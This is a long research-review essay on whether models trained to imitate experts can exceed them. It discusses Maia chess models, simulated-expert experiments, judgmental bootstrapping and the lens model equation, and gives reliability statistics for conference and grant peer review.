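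The models' advantage over the players they imitate also disappears at higher ratings. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) looked at the bots' Lichess ratings in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* and agreed that the weakest Maias seem to outperform the players they learned from. But from one Maia to the next, the model's rating rose much less than that of the players it was trained on. The model trained on 1900-rated players was clearly weaker than they were, except in bullet games, which leave players almost no time to think.

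The exception for bullet games suggests that the models' inability to look ahead, rather than a lack of variety, is a cause. Strong players calculate several moves ahead, and a model that answers in a single step has trouble reproducing the results. When Jacob and colleagues let the models look ahead, prediction accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.3% for players rated 1900 but only from 51.1% to 51.3% for players rated 1100. Their paper also describes a similar shortfall in Go, where models trained on top players' games had reached only a middling expert level.

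ChessFormer's third model may have failed for this reason, for lack of variety, or for both. Its small size is a less likely cause. Badanin played his own base model against the ChessFormer model and against Chess-GPT, which has the same number of parameters and also reads games as text. Chess-GPT did about 200 rating points better than the ChessFormer model, though it may have had better data or longer training.

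The proofs assume that a model can imitate its experts perfectly, but these models could not. A model that judges research must reproduce the competent part of expert judgment before removing noise can help it exceed the experts. Where reviewers reach their verdicts by working through a proof or checking a method, a model that has learned only to guess the verdict may fall short of them, as Maia does at the 1900 rating level.

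*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maia-3, the best predictor of human moves, matches 57.1% of them. (This Chessformer is unrelated to the ChessFormer of Zhang and colleagues.) The remaining 43% is an upper limit on the share of human moves that can't be predicted from the position, the recent moves and the players' ratings. Some of these misses are due to occasion noise, some to differences between individual players, and some may be due to patterns that a better model would find.

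### Simulated experts

Simulations let researchers set the errors themselves. Abreu and colleagues built a large network of facts about fictional people, places and things. They gave each simulated expert a copy with some of the facts replaced by plausible false ones, such as the wrong country for a city. The experts then wrote short paragraphs from their copies. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on these paragraphs and tested how many of the true facts it could complete. Because everything was fictional, the model could not have learned any of the answers beforehand.

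In the first experiment, the experts made independent errors. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when it gave its most probable answer. This is because, on a typical fact, about 20 experts agreed on the truth while the other 80 gave many different wrong answers. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy was close to the experts' own.

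This experiment demonstrates pooling clearly because each expert holds the same false belief every time, so a model of one expert would learn that expert's falsehoods as facts. Its weakness is that the researchers made the experts' errors independent, and it is not known whether scientists' errors are independent too.

The second experiment addresses the case in which nonexperts share misconceptions. Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 subject areas and varied each expert's knowledge from one area to another. They also controlled how far the experts kept to what they knew. An expert who knows a share *s* of a subject writes down a given fact about it with probability

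αs + (1 − α)

When α is 1, experts write about a subject in proportion to their knowledge of it, and when α is 0, they write about everything equally. Accuracy rose with α over the tested range of 0.8 to 1. With enough experts, it came close to 100%, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

When people share a misconception, a small change in α can change which answer is most common. Suppose that 5 specialists know a subject fully, while 95 other people each know 1% of it and otherwise hold the same false belief. When α is 1, the specialists state a given fact 5 times and the others comment about once. When α is 0.8, the specialists still state it 5 times, but the others comment about 20 times, nearly always wrongly, so the false answer becomes the most common one.

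Reviewers have to score all of a paper they agree to review, including the parts outside their field, whereas people writing their own papers can choose their subjects. Records of reviews may therefore be a worse source for this kind of learning than ordinary scientific writing.

### Learning from wrong labels

Researchers studied learning from unreliable labels long before language models. In 1988 Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proved, for yes-or-no questions, that a learner can still find the correct rule when labels flip at random, if fewer than half flip and there are enough examples. In 2017 David Rolnick and colleagues trained neural networks to recognize handwritten digits with 100 randomly labeled examples for every correctly labeled one, and accuracy stayed above 90%. The 100 random labels are spread about equally over the ten digits, so the correct digit gets about 11 labels and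 each of the others gets about 10.

Another line of work models each labeler separately. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating doctors' error rates without knowing the right answers. The method starts with a rough guess at the answers, estimates how often each doctor disagrees with it, gives more weight to the more reliable doctors, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. But if most of the doctors share an error, the method can treat the error as the right answer and give less weight to the doctors who disagree.

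Keeping disagreements between labels can be better than resolving them before training. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 survey by Alexandra Uma and others, which found that models tend to improve when they learn from all the conflicting labels instead of only the majority label. Beliaev and colleagues' method, which estimates each person's skill during training, also helped in chess endgames. Their model lost the equivalent of 3.27 pawns per move, compared with 4.00 for plain imitation and 12.30 for random moves. All three results are very poor by chess standards, so the experiment supports the method but doesn't show that it produces a good player.

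A model can, however, learn systematic errors like any other pattern. For example, in his chess project, Badanin used a large language model, Gemma-4-31B, to describe playing styles in millions of games, then trained a much smaller model to write the same kind of description. An automatic check compared the descriptions with facts measured from the board and found errors such as a sacrifice described in a game that had none.

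The larger model contradicted the board in 4.7% of its descriptions, and the smaller one in 4.5%. The smaller model had dropped the larger model's random variation but kept its false claims. Because it always gave the most probable description, its claims matched the larger model's better than a second set of descriptions from the larger model did. When Badanin retrained the smaller model only on sets of descriptions that passed the check, its error rate fell to 0.5%.

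Filtering worked there because the board provided an independent record, but it still had limits. A second large model, Apertus, contradicted the board in 18.2% of its descriptions, mostly by inventing sacrifices, and small models trained on a mixture of both sources made the same errors. Badanin kept only the Apertus descriptions that passed the check, but this brought no measurable improvement because the check covered five types of claim and missed other invented events. A research proposal has no such record to check against until results come in.

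### Models that know more than their labels

A model may also do better than its labels because its earlier training gave it information that the labelers lack. Weak-to-strong training, which Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023, is based on this idea. They trained a small, weak model on a task and used it to label new examples, some of them incorrectly. They then fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. The larger model had already learned a great deal from pretraining on text, and they tested whether imperfect labels could get it to use that knowledge or would only teach it the small model's mistakes.

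They measured success as the share of the gap that the larger model closed:

(student's accuracy − weak supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak supervisor's accuracy)

Burns and colleagues found that when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 closed roughly half the gap between its supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy it would reach with correct labels. For example, if the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the larger model would reach 80% with correct labels, closing half the gap means reaching 70% with the supervisor's labels. If the larger model already represents the right distinction, learning to apply it may be a simpler way to fit the labels than learning the supervisor's particular errors. The gain doesn't depend on a vote among many supervisors.

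The results were much weaker on the task closest to research judgment, predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, where the larger models usually closed only about 10% of the gap. Burns and colleagues also warned that a large model may copy human errors more easily than a small model's errors, because it learned from human writing. If a mistake is common among scientists, a model has probably encountered it many times before it sees any reviews.

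A commercial project from 2026 also began with a capable model and unreliable labels. Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* describes how the investment firm trained models for six tasks, such as deciding whether a news article matters to a professional investor. Thinking Machines, the AI company whose training service the firm used, published the same account. The first labels came from outside vendors who were not financial experts. The team found that these labels were often wrong, and models trained on them performed poorly despite whatever they already knew about finance.

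The team then looked for examples on which a trained model disagreed with its own training labels, and sent only those to the firm's investors for a second opinion. The final model, which also benefited from several changes to the training method, agreed with the investors' labels 84.7% of the time on held-out examples, compared with 78.2% for the best general-purpose model the team tested. The test measured agreement with investors, and the account doesn't report how often investors agree with each other, so the result can't show that the model judges better than they do.

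It is unclear from the account whether the vendors' mistakes were random or systematic, but the repair method works better on random ones. A model usually can't predict a random slip, so its prediction differs from the label and an expert sees the example. If the vendors had consistently mislabeled a certain kind of article as irrelevant, the model would have learned to do the same. Its predictions would then have matched the wrong labels, and those examples would never have reached an expert.

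## Experts compared with statistical models of their own judgments

Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested equations with a few terms that imitate experts. In a method called judgmental bootstrapping, an analyst fits a statistical model to an expert's past judgments and then uses the model instead of the expert. The analyst doesn't use the correct answers to fit the model, so this is a simple form of imitation training. In many of the studies, the researchers had the correct answers and could check whether the expert or the model was more accurate.

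### How the method works

An expert judges a set of cases, such as 100 applicants, from information that the analyst can express as numbers. Psychologists call these pieces of information cues. The analyst then runs a regression, which finds the weights that bring a sum of the cues as close as possible to the expert's judgments:

predicted judgment = a + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₙXₙ

Each X is a cue, each b is the weight the expert appears to give it, and a is a constant. For a new applicant, the analyst enters the cues and uses the equation's output as the judgment. In *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, a review of the method, Armstrong (2001) advises using more than 100 real cases and very few cues, because regressions of this kind seldom work well with more than five.

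The equation might improve on the expert even if it doesn't describe how the expert thinks, because it gives the same answer whenever the cues are the same. That removes occasion noise but leaves the expert's personal differences from other experts and any errors they share.

Armstrong describes a 1917 study in which experts rated 500 ears of corn, as people then did in spring to predict the size of the crop. The experts largely agreed with each other, and an equation closely reproduced a typical expert's ratings. But the equation's output correlated only weakly with the actual yield, because it reproduced the experts' mistake of putting too much weight on the length of the ear.

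### Clinicians and admissions committees

The best-known test, Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), used the results of 861 psychiatric patients on the MMPI, a personality test that yields 11 scores per person. Hospitals and clinics had diagnosed every patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists, who saw only the test scores, rated each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Goldberg fitted one equation to each psychologist's ratings. He compared the psychologists with their equations by validity, the correlation between their judgments and the diagnoses (1 is perfect and 0 is useless).

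| Source of the judgment | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |
| Typical clinician's model | 0.31 |
| Model of the 29 clinicians' average rating | 0.33 |
| Average rating of the 29 clinicians | 0.35 |
| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 |
| Most accurate clinician's model among the 29 | 0.43 |
| Equation fitted to the diagnoses themselves | 0.46 |

Twenty-five of the 29 models were more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, though the advantage was small. When Goldberg fitted the models to only 123 patients and tested them on the other 738, 79% were still more accurate than their clinicians.

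A typical model therefore beat a typical clinician but not the panel, and was far behind the best clinician. One model did beat the best clinician, but picking it out requires knowing the diagnoses. Goldberg looked for a way to identify the best clinician without them, but neither a clinician's consistency nor their agreement with the group was a reliable guide.

Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, applied the method to his own department's PhD admissions in 1971. According to Armstrong, the equation's output correlated 0.78 with the committee's decisions on 384 applicants, and the committee admitted nobody from the 55% the equation ranked lowest. The department could therefore have used the equation to screen out those applicants without losing anyone the committee admitted.

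The evidence that the model chose better students than the committee is much weaker. Dawes reports in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that the correlation with later faculty ratings was 0.19 for the committee and 0.25 for its model. The committee's figure comes from only 23 students, because the rating scale had changed from year to year, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.56. Faculty could also rate only the students the committee had admitted, so nobody learned how the rejected applicants would have done.

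A 1971 study by Nancy Wiggins and Eileen Kohen found a larger gain. In it, 80 psychology graduate students predicted the first-year grades of 90 others from ten cues. Dawes reports an average correlation of 0.33 for the judges and 0.50 for their models, and every model predicted grades more accurately than the person it imitated. However, the judges had no particular expertise in admissions.

### The lens model equation

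Whether a model will beat its expert depends on a few measurable quantities. The lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, treats the cues as a lens through which a person sees an outcome. It requires two regressions on the same cues, one that predicts the outcomes and one that predicts the expert's judgments. The expert's validity is then

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

- Re is the correlation between the outcomes and the predictions of the outcome regression. No weighted sum of these cues can do better.
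- Rs is the correlation between the expert's judgments and the predictions of the expert regression. It is high when the expert sticks closely to a linear rule.
- G is the correlation between the two regressions' predictions. It is high when the expert weights the cues in roughly the right proportions.
- C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It is positive when the expert tends to depart from the usual rule in the right direction, for instance because of a detail that the cues omit.

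Suppose G is 0.9, Re is 0.6, Rs is 0.7 and C is 0.1. The linear part of the expert's validity is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.378. The unmodeled part is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.714 = 0.057, so the expert's validity is about 0.44.

The model follows the expert's rule perfectly, which sets Rs to 1 and removes the second term. Its validity is therefore G·Re, or 0.54. Subtracting the expert's validity from the model's gives

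model − expert = G·Re·(1−Rs) − C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

The first term is the gain from removing inconsistency, and the second is the loss of whatever the expert knew beyond the linear rule. The model loses when the second term is larger. Solving for C, this happens when

C > G · [Re / √(1−Re²)] · √[(1−Rs) / (1+Rs)]

In the example, the expert wins once C exceeds 0.28. The table gives this threshold for other values, with G still at 0.9.

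| | Cues predict outcomes fairly well (Re = 0.6) | Cues predict outcomes poorly (Re = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert follows a linear rule loosely (Rs = 0.7) | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Expert follows a linear rule closely (Rs = 0.9) | 0.15 | 0.06 |

The right-hand column is probably closer to research. If a handful of scores is a weak predictor of how a project will turn out, an expert needs only a little knowledge beyond those scores to beat a perfectly consistent equation.

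Goldberg's results fit this account. For his typical clinician, Rs was 0.77 and C was 0.08, so a model gained slightly more validity by removing inconsistency than it lost by discarding knowledge outside the linear rule. For the clinicians' average rating, Rs was 0.89 and C was 0.13. Averaging had already removed much of the random variation, and the part of the ratings that the linear rule missed contained more real knowledge. A model fitted to the average was therefore slightly less valid than the average itself, at 0.33 compared with 0.35.

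A low Rs can come from occasion noise or from a sensible rule that isn't linear, so the name psychologists often give it, "consistency", can mislead. Only repeated judgments of the same cases can separate the two causes. Validity is a correlation, so errors that shift every judgment equally don't affect it. If all reviewers undervalued every proposal by one point, as in the earlier example, r would not change.

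### How often the model wins

Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, combined this kind of analysis with results from many studies. He concluded that bootstrapping improves judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions, so people can use it even where nobody knows the correct answers. Armstrong's later review found eleven direct comparisons, in which the models were more accurate in eight, less accurate in one and about equal in two.

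The largest collection is a meta-analysis, *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), a working paper that covers 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers and almost 320,000 individual judgments. (The 2008 journal version covers 249 tasks from 86 papers.) On average, people's validity was 0.55 and their models' was 0.64. The models' figure is calculated as G·Re, and Karelaia and Hogarth caution that only tests on new cases can really establish it.

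Most of those tasks used novices, often in laboratories. The model's average advantage was 0.11 over novices but only 0.01 over experts, who took part in 27 tasks. The experts were no less consistent than the novices, but their C was much higher (0.17 against 0.03). With the experts' average values, the lens equation implies that a model gains about 0.09 by removing inconsistency and loses about 0.06 by discarding what the experts knew beyond the linear rule.

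*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) excluded studies in which people received feedback or could learn during the task, and found no clear evidence that expertise matters. It lists 39 tasks from medicine, business, education and psychology. The model was ahead in 28, behind in 10 and level in one, with a median advantage of 0.04. The two meta-analyses reach different conclusions about expertise, but in both the typical gain for real professional judgments appears small.

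Experts sometimes outperform the models of their judgments. In a 1976 study by Robert Libby, 43 bank loan officers judged from five financial ratios which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers correctly classified 74% of the firms, and their models 72%. Goldberg noticed that some of the ratios had very lopsided distributions. After he rescaled them, the share of models that beat their loan officers rose from 23% to 72%. A model can therefore do worse than the expert because the analyst coded the cues badly, even if the expert has no special insight.

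In Armstrong's review, the models lost to the experts only once, in a study where interviewers rated 26,197 Israeli conscripts on six traits and then gave an overall prediction of success. The overall predictions had a correlation of 0.230 with later disciplinary records, compared with 0.216 for models built from the trait ratings. Armstrong attributes this to the interviewers wrongly giving credit for independence, which the models did more consistently. This can't be the full explanation, because under the lens equation, following the same rule more consistently raises validity as long as G is positive. The interviewers could predict better than the models only if their departures from the rule contained some real information about the conscripts.

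### Random and equal weights

Dawes originally explained the success of bootstrapping much as Goldberg did, arguing that experts follow valid principles poorly and that the equation extracts those principles. A year later, he said "I was wrong" and withdrew the explanation in a talk titled *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972).

He had asked what would happen if the weights came from no expert at all. For each data set, an assistant generated 10,000 equations with random weights. The only human contribution was the choice of cues and the direction of each one, so that a higher test score always counted in an applicant's favor. Dawes also tried giving every cue the same weight, after putting the cues on a common scale. He and Bernard Corrigan published the results in 1974, and Dawes's 1979 article gives these correlations with the true outcomes:

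| Task | People | Models of the people | Random weights (average) | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon PhD students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Value of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

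Equal weights beat the models of the people in all five tasks, and random weights roughly matched or beat those models in all but the last.

Part of the explanation is that the exact weights matter little when every cue has the correct sign. If one rule gives the first of two uncorrelated cues double weight and another gives the second double weight, the two rules' scores still have a correlation of 0.80. If the cues themselves have a correlation of 0.5, as test scores and grades might, the correlation between the rules' scores rises to 0.93. Averaging a very large number of rules with random weights produces equal weights, so equal weights beat the average random rule for the same reason that a panel beats its typical member.

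The table can also be used to check what the experts' own weights contributed. The best-fitting equation for the Illinois grades had a validity of 0.69. Dividing a rule's validity by this figure gives its G, which is about 0.72 for the students' models and 0.87 for equal weights. The students' weights were therefore further from the best-fitting weights than equal weights were.

This weakens the case that bootstrapping distills expertise. In these studies, almost any consistent rule that used the same cues in the right directions would have produced most of the gain over people. The ellipse task is a partial exception, because the models of the people clearly beat random weights. Those people had practiced for 11 days and learned the correct value after every trial, which is far better feedback than reviewers of research get.

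The models still depended on experts, who chose the cues and knew whether each one predicted a higher or lower outcome. Dawes concluded that people are good at finding and coding the relevant information but bad at combining it. In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity had almost no correlation with how long the patients survived, and a model of those ratings did not help. But the individual features they had recorded did predict survival when Einhorn weighted them by fitting an equation to the survival times.

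### Reviewers and grant panels

Peer review produces data suited to bootstrapping. Many conferences and funders ask reviewers to score a submission on several criteria, such as originality and technical quality, and then give an overall recommendation. Reviewers often disagree about the same paper, partly because they weigh the criteria differently.

Ritesh Noothigattu, Nihar Shah and Ariel Procaccia address this cause in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (2021). They fit a single rule for a whole community of reviewers that converts criterion scores into an overall recommendation, and applied it to reviews from IJCAI 2017, a large AI conference. The rule doesn't have to be linear, but a higher score on a criterion can never lower the recommendation. A conference could apply it to each reviewer's criterion scores, so that whether a paper is accepted would depend less on whether its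 reviewers cared mostly about experiments or novelty.

They had no correct recommendations to compare against, so they had to choose a measure of fit on other grounds. They set out three conditions that a fair rule should meet, one of which is that reviewers can't pull the results toward their own opinions by misreporting them. Within the family of measures they considered, only minimizing the sum of absolute differences meets all three. This measure favors the middle opinion over the average one. If three reviewers give a paper identical criterion scores but recommend 4, 7 and 7, the best-fitting recommendation is 7, whereas minimizing squared error would give 6.

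The common rule removes differences in how reviewers weigh the criteria, along with any random variation in how the same reviewer weighs them from one occasion to the next. It can't correct shared errors in the criterion scores, and it uses whatever weights the community favors, even if they are wrong.

In a much larger study, *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes* (2016), Matthew Eblen and colleagues analyzed more than 123,700 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Of five criterion scores, the score for research approach was the main predictor of both the overall score and the funding decision, followed by the score for significance. These findings describe what reviewers reward, but they don't establish whether approach deserves the most weight.

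Neither study checks a fitted rule against how the research turned out, and few tests do. None of Armstrong's eleven comparisons involves papers or grants. The small studies of graduate students are closest in subject, while the closest in design are those in which interviewers scored people on several traits before giving an overall rating, as reviewers do with papers. In one of these, the very large study of conscripts, the models did slightly worse than the interviewers. In another, with three job interviewers and 57 people who were later hired, the models did much better than two of the interviewers and tied with the third. This is thin and conflicting evidence that an equation built from reviewers' scores would judge research better than the reviewers do.

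A proper test would also need results for work that reviewers rejected. These are easier to find for papers than for grants, because authors can publish a rejected paper elsewhere.

Armstrong cites experiments in which reviewers were biased against new findings, especially surprising and important ones, and suggests that researchers with such findings should hope for an unreliable system. Suppose a reviewer's usual rule is to reject every surprising paper, but noise reverses one verdict in five. The reviewer then accepts one surprising paper in five, while a perfectly consistent model of the reviewer accepts none. The model could still be more accurate than the reviewer across all papers, because surprising ones are a small minority.

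### What a few scores leave out

Criterion scores are a poor summary of a proposal. Two proposals can both receive a 7 for technical quality when one has a slightly small sample and the other depends on an instrument that can't measure the effect. The scores also don't record whether an earlier experiment already answered the question or whether the proposed control group makes sense. A reviewer who notices these problems may change the overall recommendation, and C in the lens equation reflects that knowledge.

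The psychologist Paul Meehl called decisive facts outside a model "broken leg" cues. An equation that predicts horse races from past results will fail badly if a horse has a broken leg, which anyone at the track can see. Armstrong writes that no researcher had found this to be a serious problem in practice. But research proposals often contain a hidden fatal flaw, which is rare in test scores and financial ratios.

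Adding up scores can hide a serious flaw even when one of the scores reflects it. A proposal that scores 9 on four criteria and 1 on technical soundness averages 7.4, so it ranks above a proposal that scores 7 on all five. If the 1 means that the experiment can't work, the first proposal is worthless. An analyst could add a rule that rejects any proposal with a very low score for soundness, but the rule works only if someone anticipates the problem and the reviewer gives the low score.

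Language models that read the full text remove much of this limitation. Nobody has to choose the cues or turn them into numbers, and the model can respond to a particular combination of method and question. The text should predict outcomes better than five scores do, and a model trained on it can learn some of the knowledge that a regression would miss, which the lens equation measures with C. This matters most for experts, because their unmodeled knowledge nearly canceled the advantage of their linear models in Karelaia and Hogarth's data.

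The same flexibility removes some safeguards. An equation with five weights can learn only a few errors, and an analyst can spot one by reading the weights, as with the length of the corn ears. People also decided whether each cue in Dawes's random equations raised or lowered the score. A language model has to infer from the reviews which features count in a proposal's favor, so it may learn to reward polished prose if reviewers do. It also may not be perfectly consistent, since rewording a prompt can change the score it gives.

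Dawes's results also suggest that any such model should be compared with an equal-weight average of the reviewers' own criterion scores. If a language model trained on reviews predicts research outcomes better than individual reviewers do, the improvement might come from what it learned about good research, or only from applying a reasonable rule the same way every time. The equal-weight average is also perfectly consistent and requires no training, so the language model would have to beat it as well.

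## How consistently reviewers judge the same research

Removing noise from expert judgments helps only as much as the noise harmed them. To measure how noisy research reviews are, several organizations have sent the same papers or grant proposals to separate groups of reviewers and compared the results.

### Duplicate reviews at NeurIPS

In 2014 the program chairs of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, gave about 10% of submissions to two independent committees. On each committee, a paper had at least three reviewers and an area chair, a senior researcher who oversees the reviews and helps make the decision. The chairs' paper, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021), reports the results for 166 submissions. The committees accepted the same 22 papers, rejected the same 101 and disagreed about the other 43, or 26%. Each committee rejected about half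 of the papers that the other accepted.

The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers, without telling the reviewers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees disagreed about 203 papers, or 23%. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time.

That may sound like a coin toss, but committees that accepted 22.7% of papers at random, the actual rate, would reject 77% of each other's choices. Cohen's kappa is a common measure of agreement that allows for luck:

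κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. In 2021 the committees agreed on 77.0% of papers, and random committees would have agreed on 64.9%, so kappa was 0.121 / 0.351, or about 0.34. In 2014 it was about 0.31. Submissions grew more than fivefold between those years, with no visible loss of consistency.

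The 23% figure could reasonably be higher or lower. It includes 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their first reviews, which are counted as agreements. Excluding them raises disagreement to 26.6%. But many of the split decisions were close. Area chairs could mark a decision as one they would be willing to change, and counting those decisions as agreeing with the opposite decision lowers disagreement to 16%.

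Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, calls these two experiments the only direct measurements of how often a conference would reverse its own decisions. Instead of running a new experiment, Huang simulated second committees for 2017 to 2025 using public scores from ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. The simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no clear trend over time. These figures are probably too low, because the method gave 21.9% instead of 26.6% when Huang checked it against NeurIPS 2021. One likely reason is that ICLR publishes scores only after reviewers have seen each other's opinions. If reviewers moved their scores closer together as a result, the method counts that as agreement about the paper's quality.

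### From one review to many

Most journals and funders have no second committee to compare with, so researchers compare individual reviewers' scores instead. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between submissions:

r = variance between submissions / (variance between submissions + variance among reviews of the same submission)

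It also equals the expected correlation between two independent reviewers of the same submissions. In the rest of this section, "the reliability of one review" refers to this value.

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies of reviewer agreement covering 19,443 manuscripts. The mean intraclass correlation was 0.34, and studies that reported kappa instead had a mean of 0.17. The true figures may be lower, because studies with more manuscripts found less agreement. The mean intraclass correlation fell to 0.23 under a method that gives large studies more weight.

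Conference reviewers seem to be about as consistent. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that two reviewers agree on which of two papers is better 61% of the time, based on 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. If scores follow a normal distribution, this corresponds to a reliability of about 0.34.

Averaging several reviews improves reliability by a predictable amount. The differences between submissions stay the same, while the variance among reviews of the same submission shrinks in proportion to the number of reviews, *k*. Substituting this into the definition gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

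reliability of the average = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

If one review has a reliability of 0.3, the average of ten reviews has a reliability of 3 / 3.7, or 0.81. The square root of an average's reliability is its correlation with the consensus, the average score that an unlimited number of such reviewers would give.

| Reviews averaged | Reliability | Correlation with the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
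| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

The formula also shows a problem in Cortes and Lawrence's analysis. They divided the variance of the 2014 scores into 1.28 for the paper, 0.24 for each reviewer's general harshness or leniency, and 1.27 for one reviewer's opinion of one paper. With harshness and leniency removed, a single review has a reliability of 0.50, which they consider consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' scores. But each committee's score was an average of about three reviews, so the formula predicts a correlation of about 0.75.

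The 0.55 figure implies a reliability of only about 0.29 for one review. Reviewers on the same committee may have moved toward each other's scores during discussion, which would make each review look more reliable than it was. In 2021, the committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.575 before discussion. Papers usually had four reviewers, by Huang's count, so this correlation implies a reliability of about 0.25 for one review.

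### Grant proposals

In 1981 Jonathan Cole, Stephen Cole and Gary Simon published an early test of reviewer consistency in *Science*. They took 150 proposals in chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics that the US National Science Foundation had recently judged, half of which it had funded. New reviewers, about four per proposal, scored them again. *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review* (Harnad, 1985) reports that the new scores "reversed" a quarter of the funding decisions. Cole, Cole and Simon concluded that a proposal's fate depends about half on its merits and its author, and half on which reviewers it happens to get.

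Harnad objects that nobody made any new decisions. The researchers ranked the 50 proposals in each field twice, by old and by new average score, and counted a reversal whenever a proposal was in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. The count therefore only restates the correlations of 0.60 to 0.66 between the old and new averages. The arithmetic supports him, since normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.63 would put about 28% of proposals in different halves, compared with 50% by chance. These correlations imply a reliability of about 0.3 for a single review.

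Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, reconstructed the review process at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They had 43 reviewers judge 25 applications and found no agreement in either the scores or the written critiques.

However, NIH had already funded all 25 applications, so they were probably similar in quality. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) points out that reliability must fall when the submissions differ less, even if reviewers are just as careful. The estimate of zero also came from only 83 ratings, and its 95% confidence interval extends to 0.14. In a sample of 2,076 NIH applications across the full range of quality, the paper found a reliability of 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three.

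Discussion among reviewers doesn't make separate panels agree. Carnes and Pier (2017) presented results from mock NIH panels using Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.08 for individual reviewers and rose to 0.67 within panels after discussion. Between panels, it was −0.05 after discussion, so the panels agreed no more than chance would predict. A model trained on one panel's final scores could therefore learn opinions that another panel would not share.

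The largest recent study is *Why do reviewers disagree?* by Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), which draws on 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of one review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. To reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application, but they had three to five on average. An earlier study of 8,329 Austrian proposals, *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* by Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012), found a reliability of 0.26.

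| Reviews | Reliability of one review |
|---|---|
| Journal manuscripts (Bornmann and colleagues) | 0.23 to 0.34 |
| NIH applications, full range (Erosheva and colleagues) | 0.34 |
| US National Science Foundation proposals (implied by correlations in Harnad) | about 0.3 |
| NeurIPS papers (implied by correlations between committees) | 0.25 to 0.29 |
| Austrian proposals (Mutz and colleagues) | 0.26 |
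| Norwegian proposals (Hesselberg and colleagues) | 0.18 to 0.29 |

These figures are similar even though the fields, decades and scoring scales differ widely. Reviewers' shared view of the work accounts for only a fifth to a third of the variation in individual review scores.

### What reviewers disagree about

That remainder combines occasion noise, personal differences and reasonable disagreement about what matters, so not all of it is noise in the everyday sense. Most studies can't separate the three. Two committees may reach different verdicts because they have different members, or because the same people would have decided differently a week later.

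| Design | What it can isolate |
|---|---|
| Two committees judge the same submissions once | Nothing; all the sources of disagreement are mixed |
| Each reviewer scores many submissions that others also score | General harshness or leniency |
| A reviewer scores the same submission again after forgetting it | Occasion noise |
| Several reviewers score the same set of submissions twice | Occasion noise, harshness and stable reactions to particular submissions |

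None of the studies above had any reviewer score the same submission twice, so the size of occasion noise in research review remains unknown. Differences in reviewers' general harshness can be measured, and they are minor. They made up about 9% of the total variance in the 2014 NeurIPS scores. Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that adjusting for every reviewer's leniency or strictness would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most disagreement comes from how particular reviewers respond to particular submissions.

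Some of the disagreement between reviewers probably reflects their stable habits. In *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, Hamilton (2018) quotes a member of Pier's team as saying that reviewers were "internally consistent" but differed in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score. This suggests personal differences, although a reviewer who is consistent across applications might still score the same application differently a second time.

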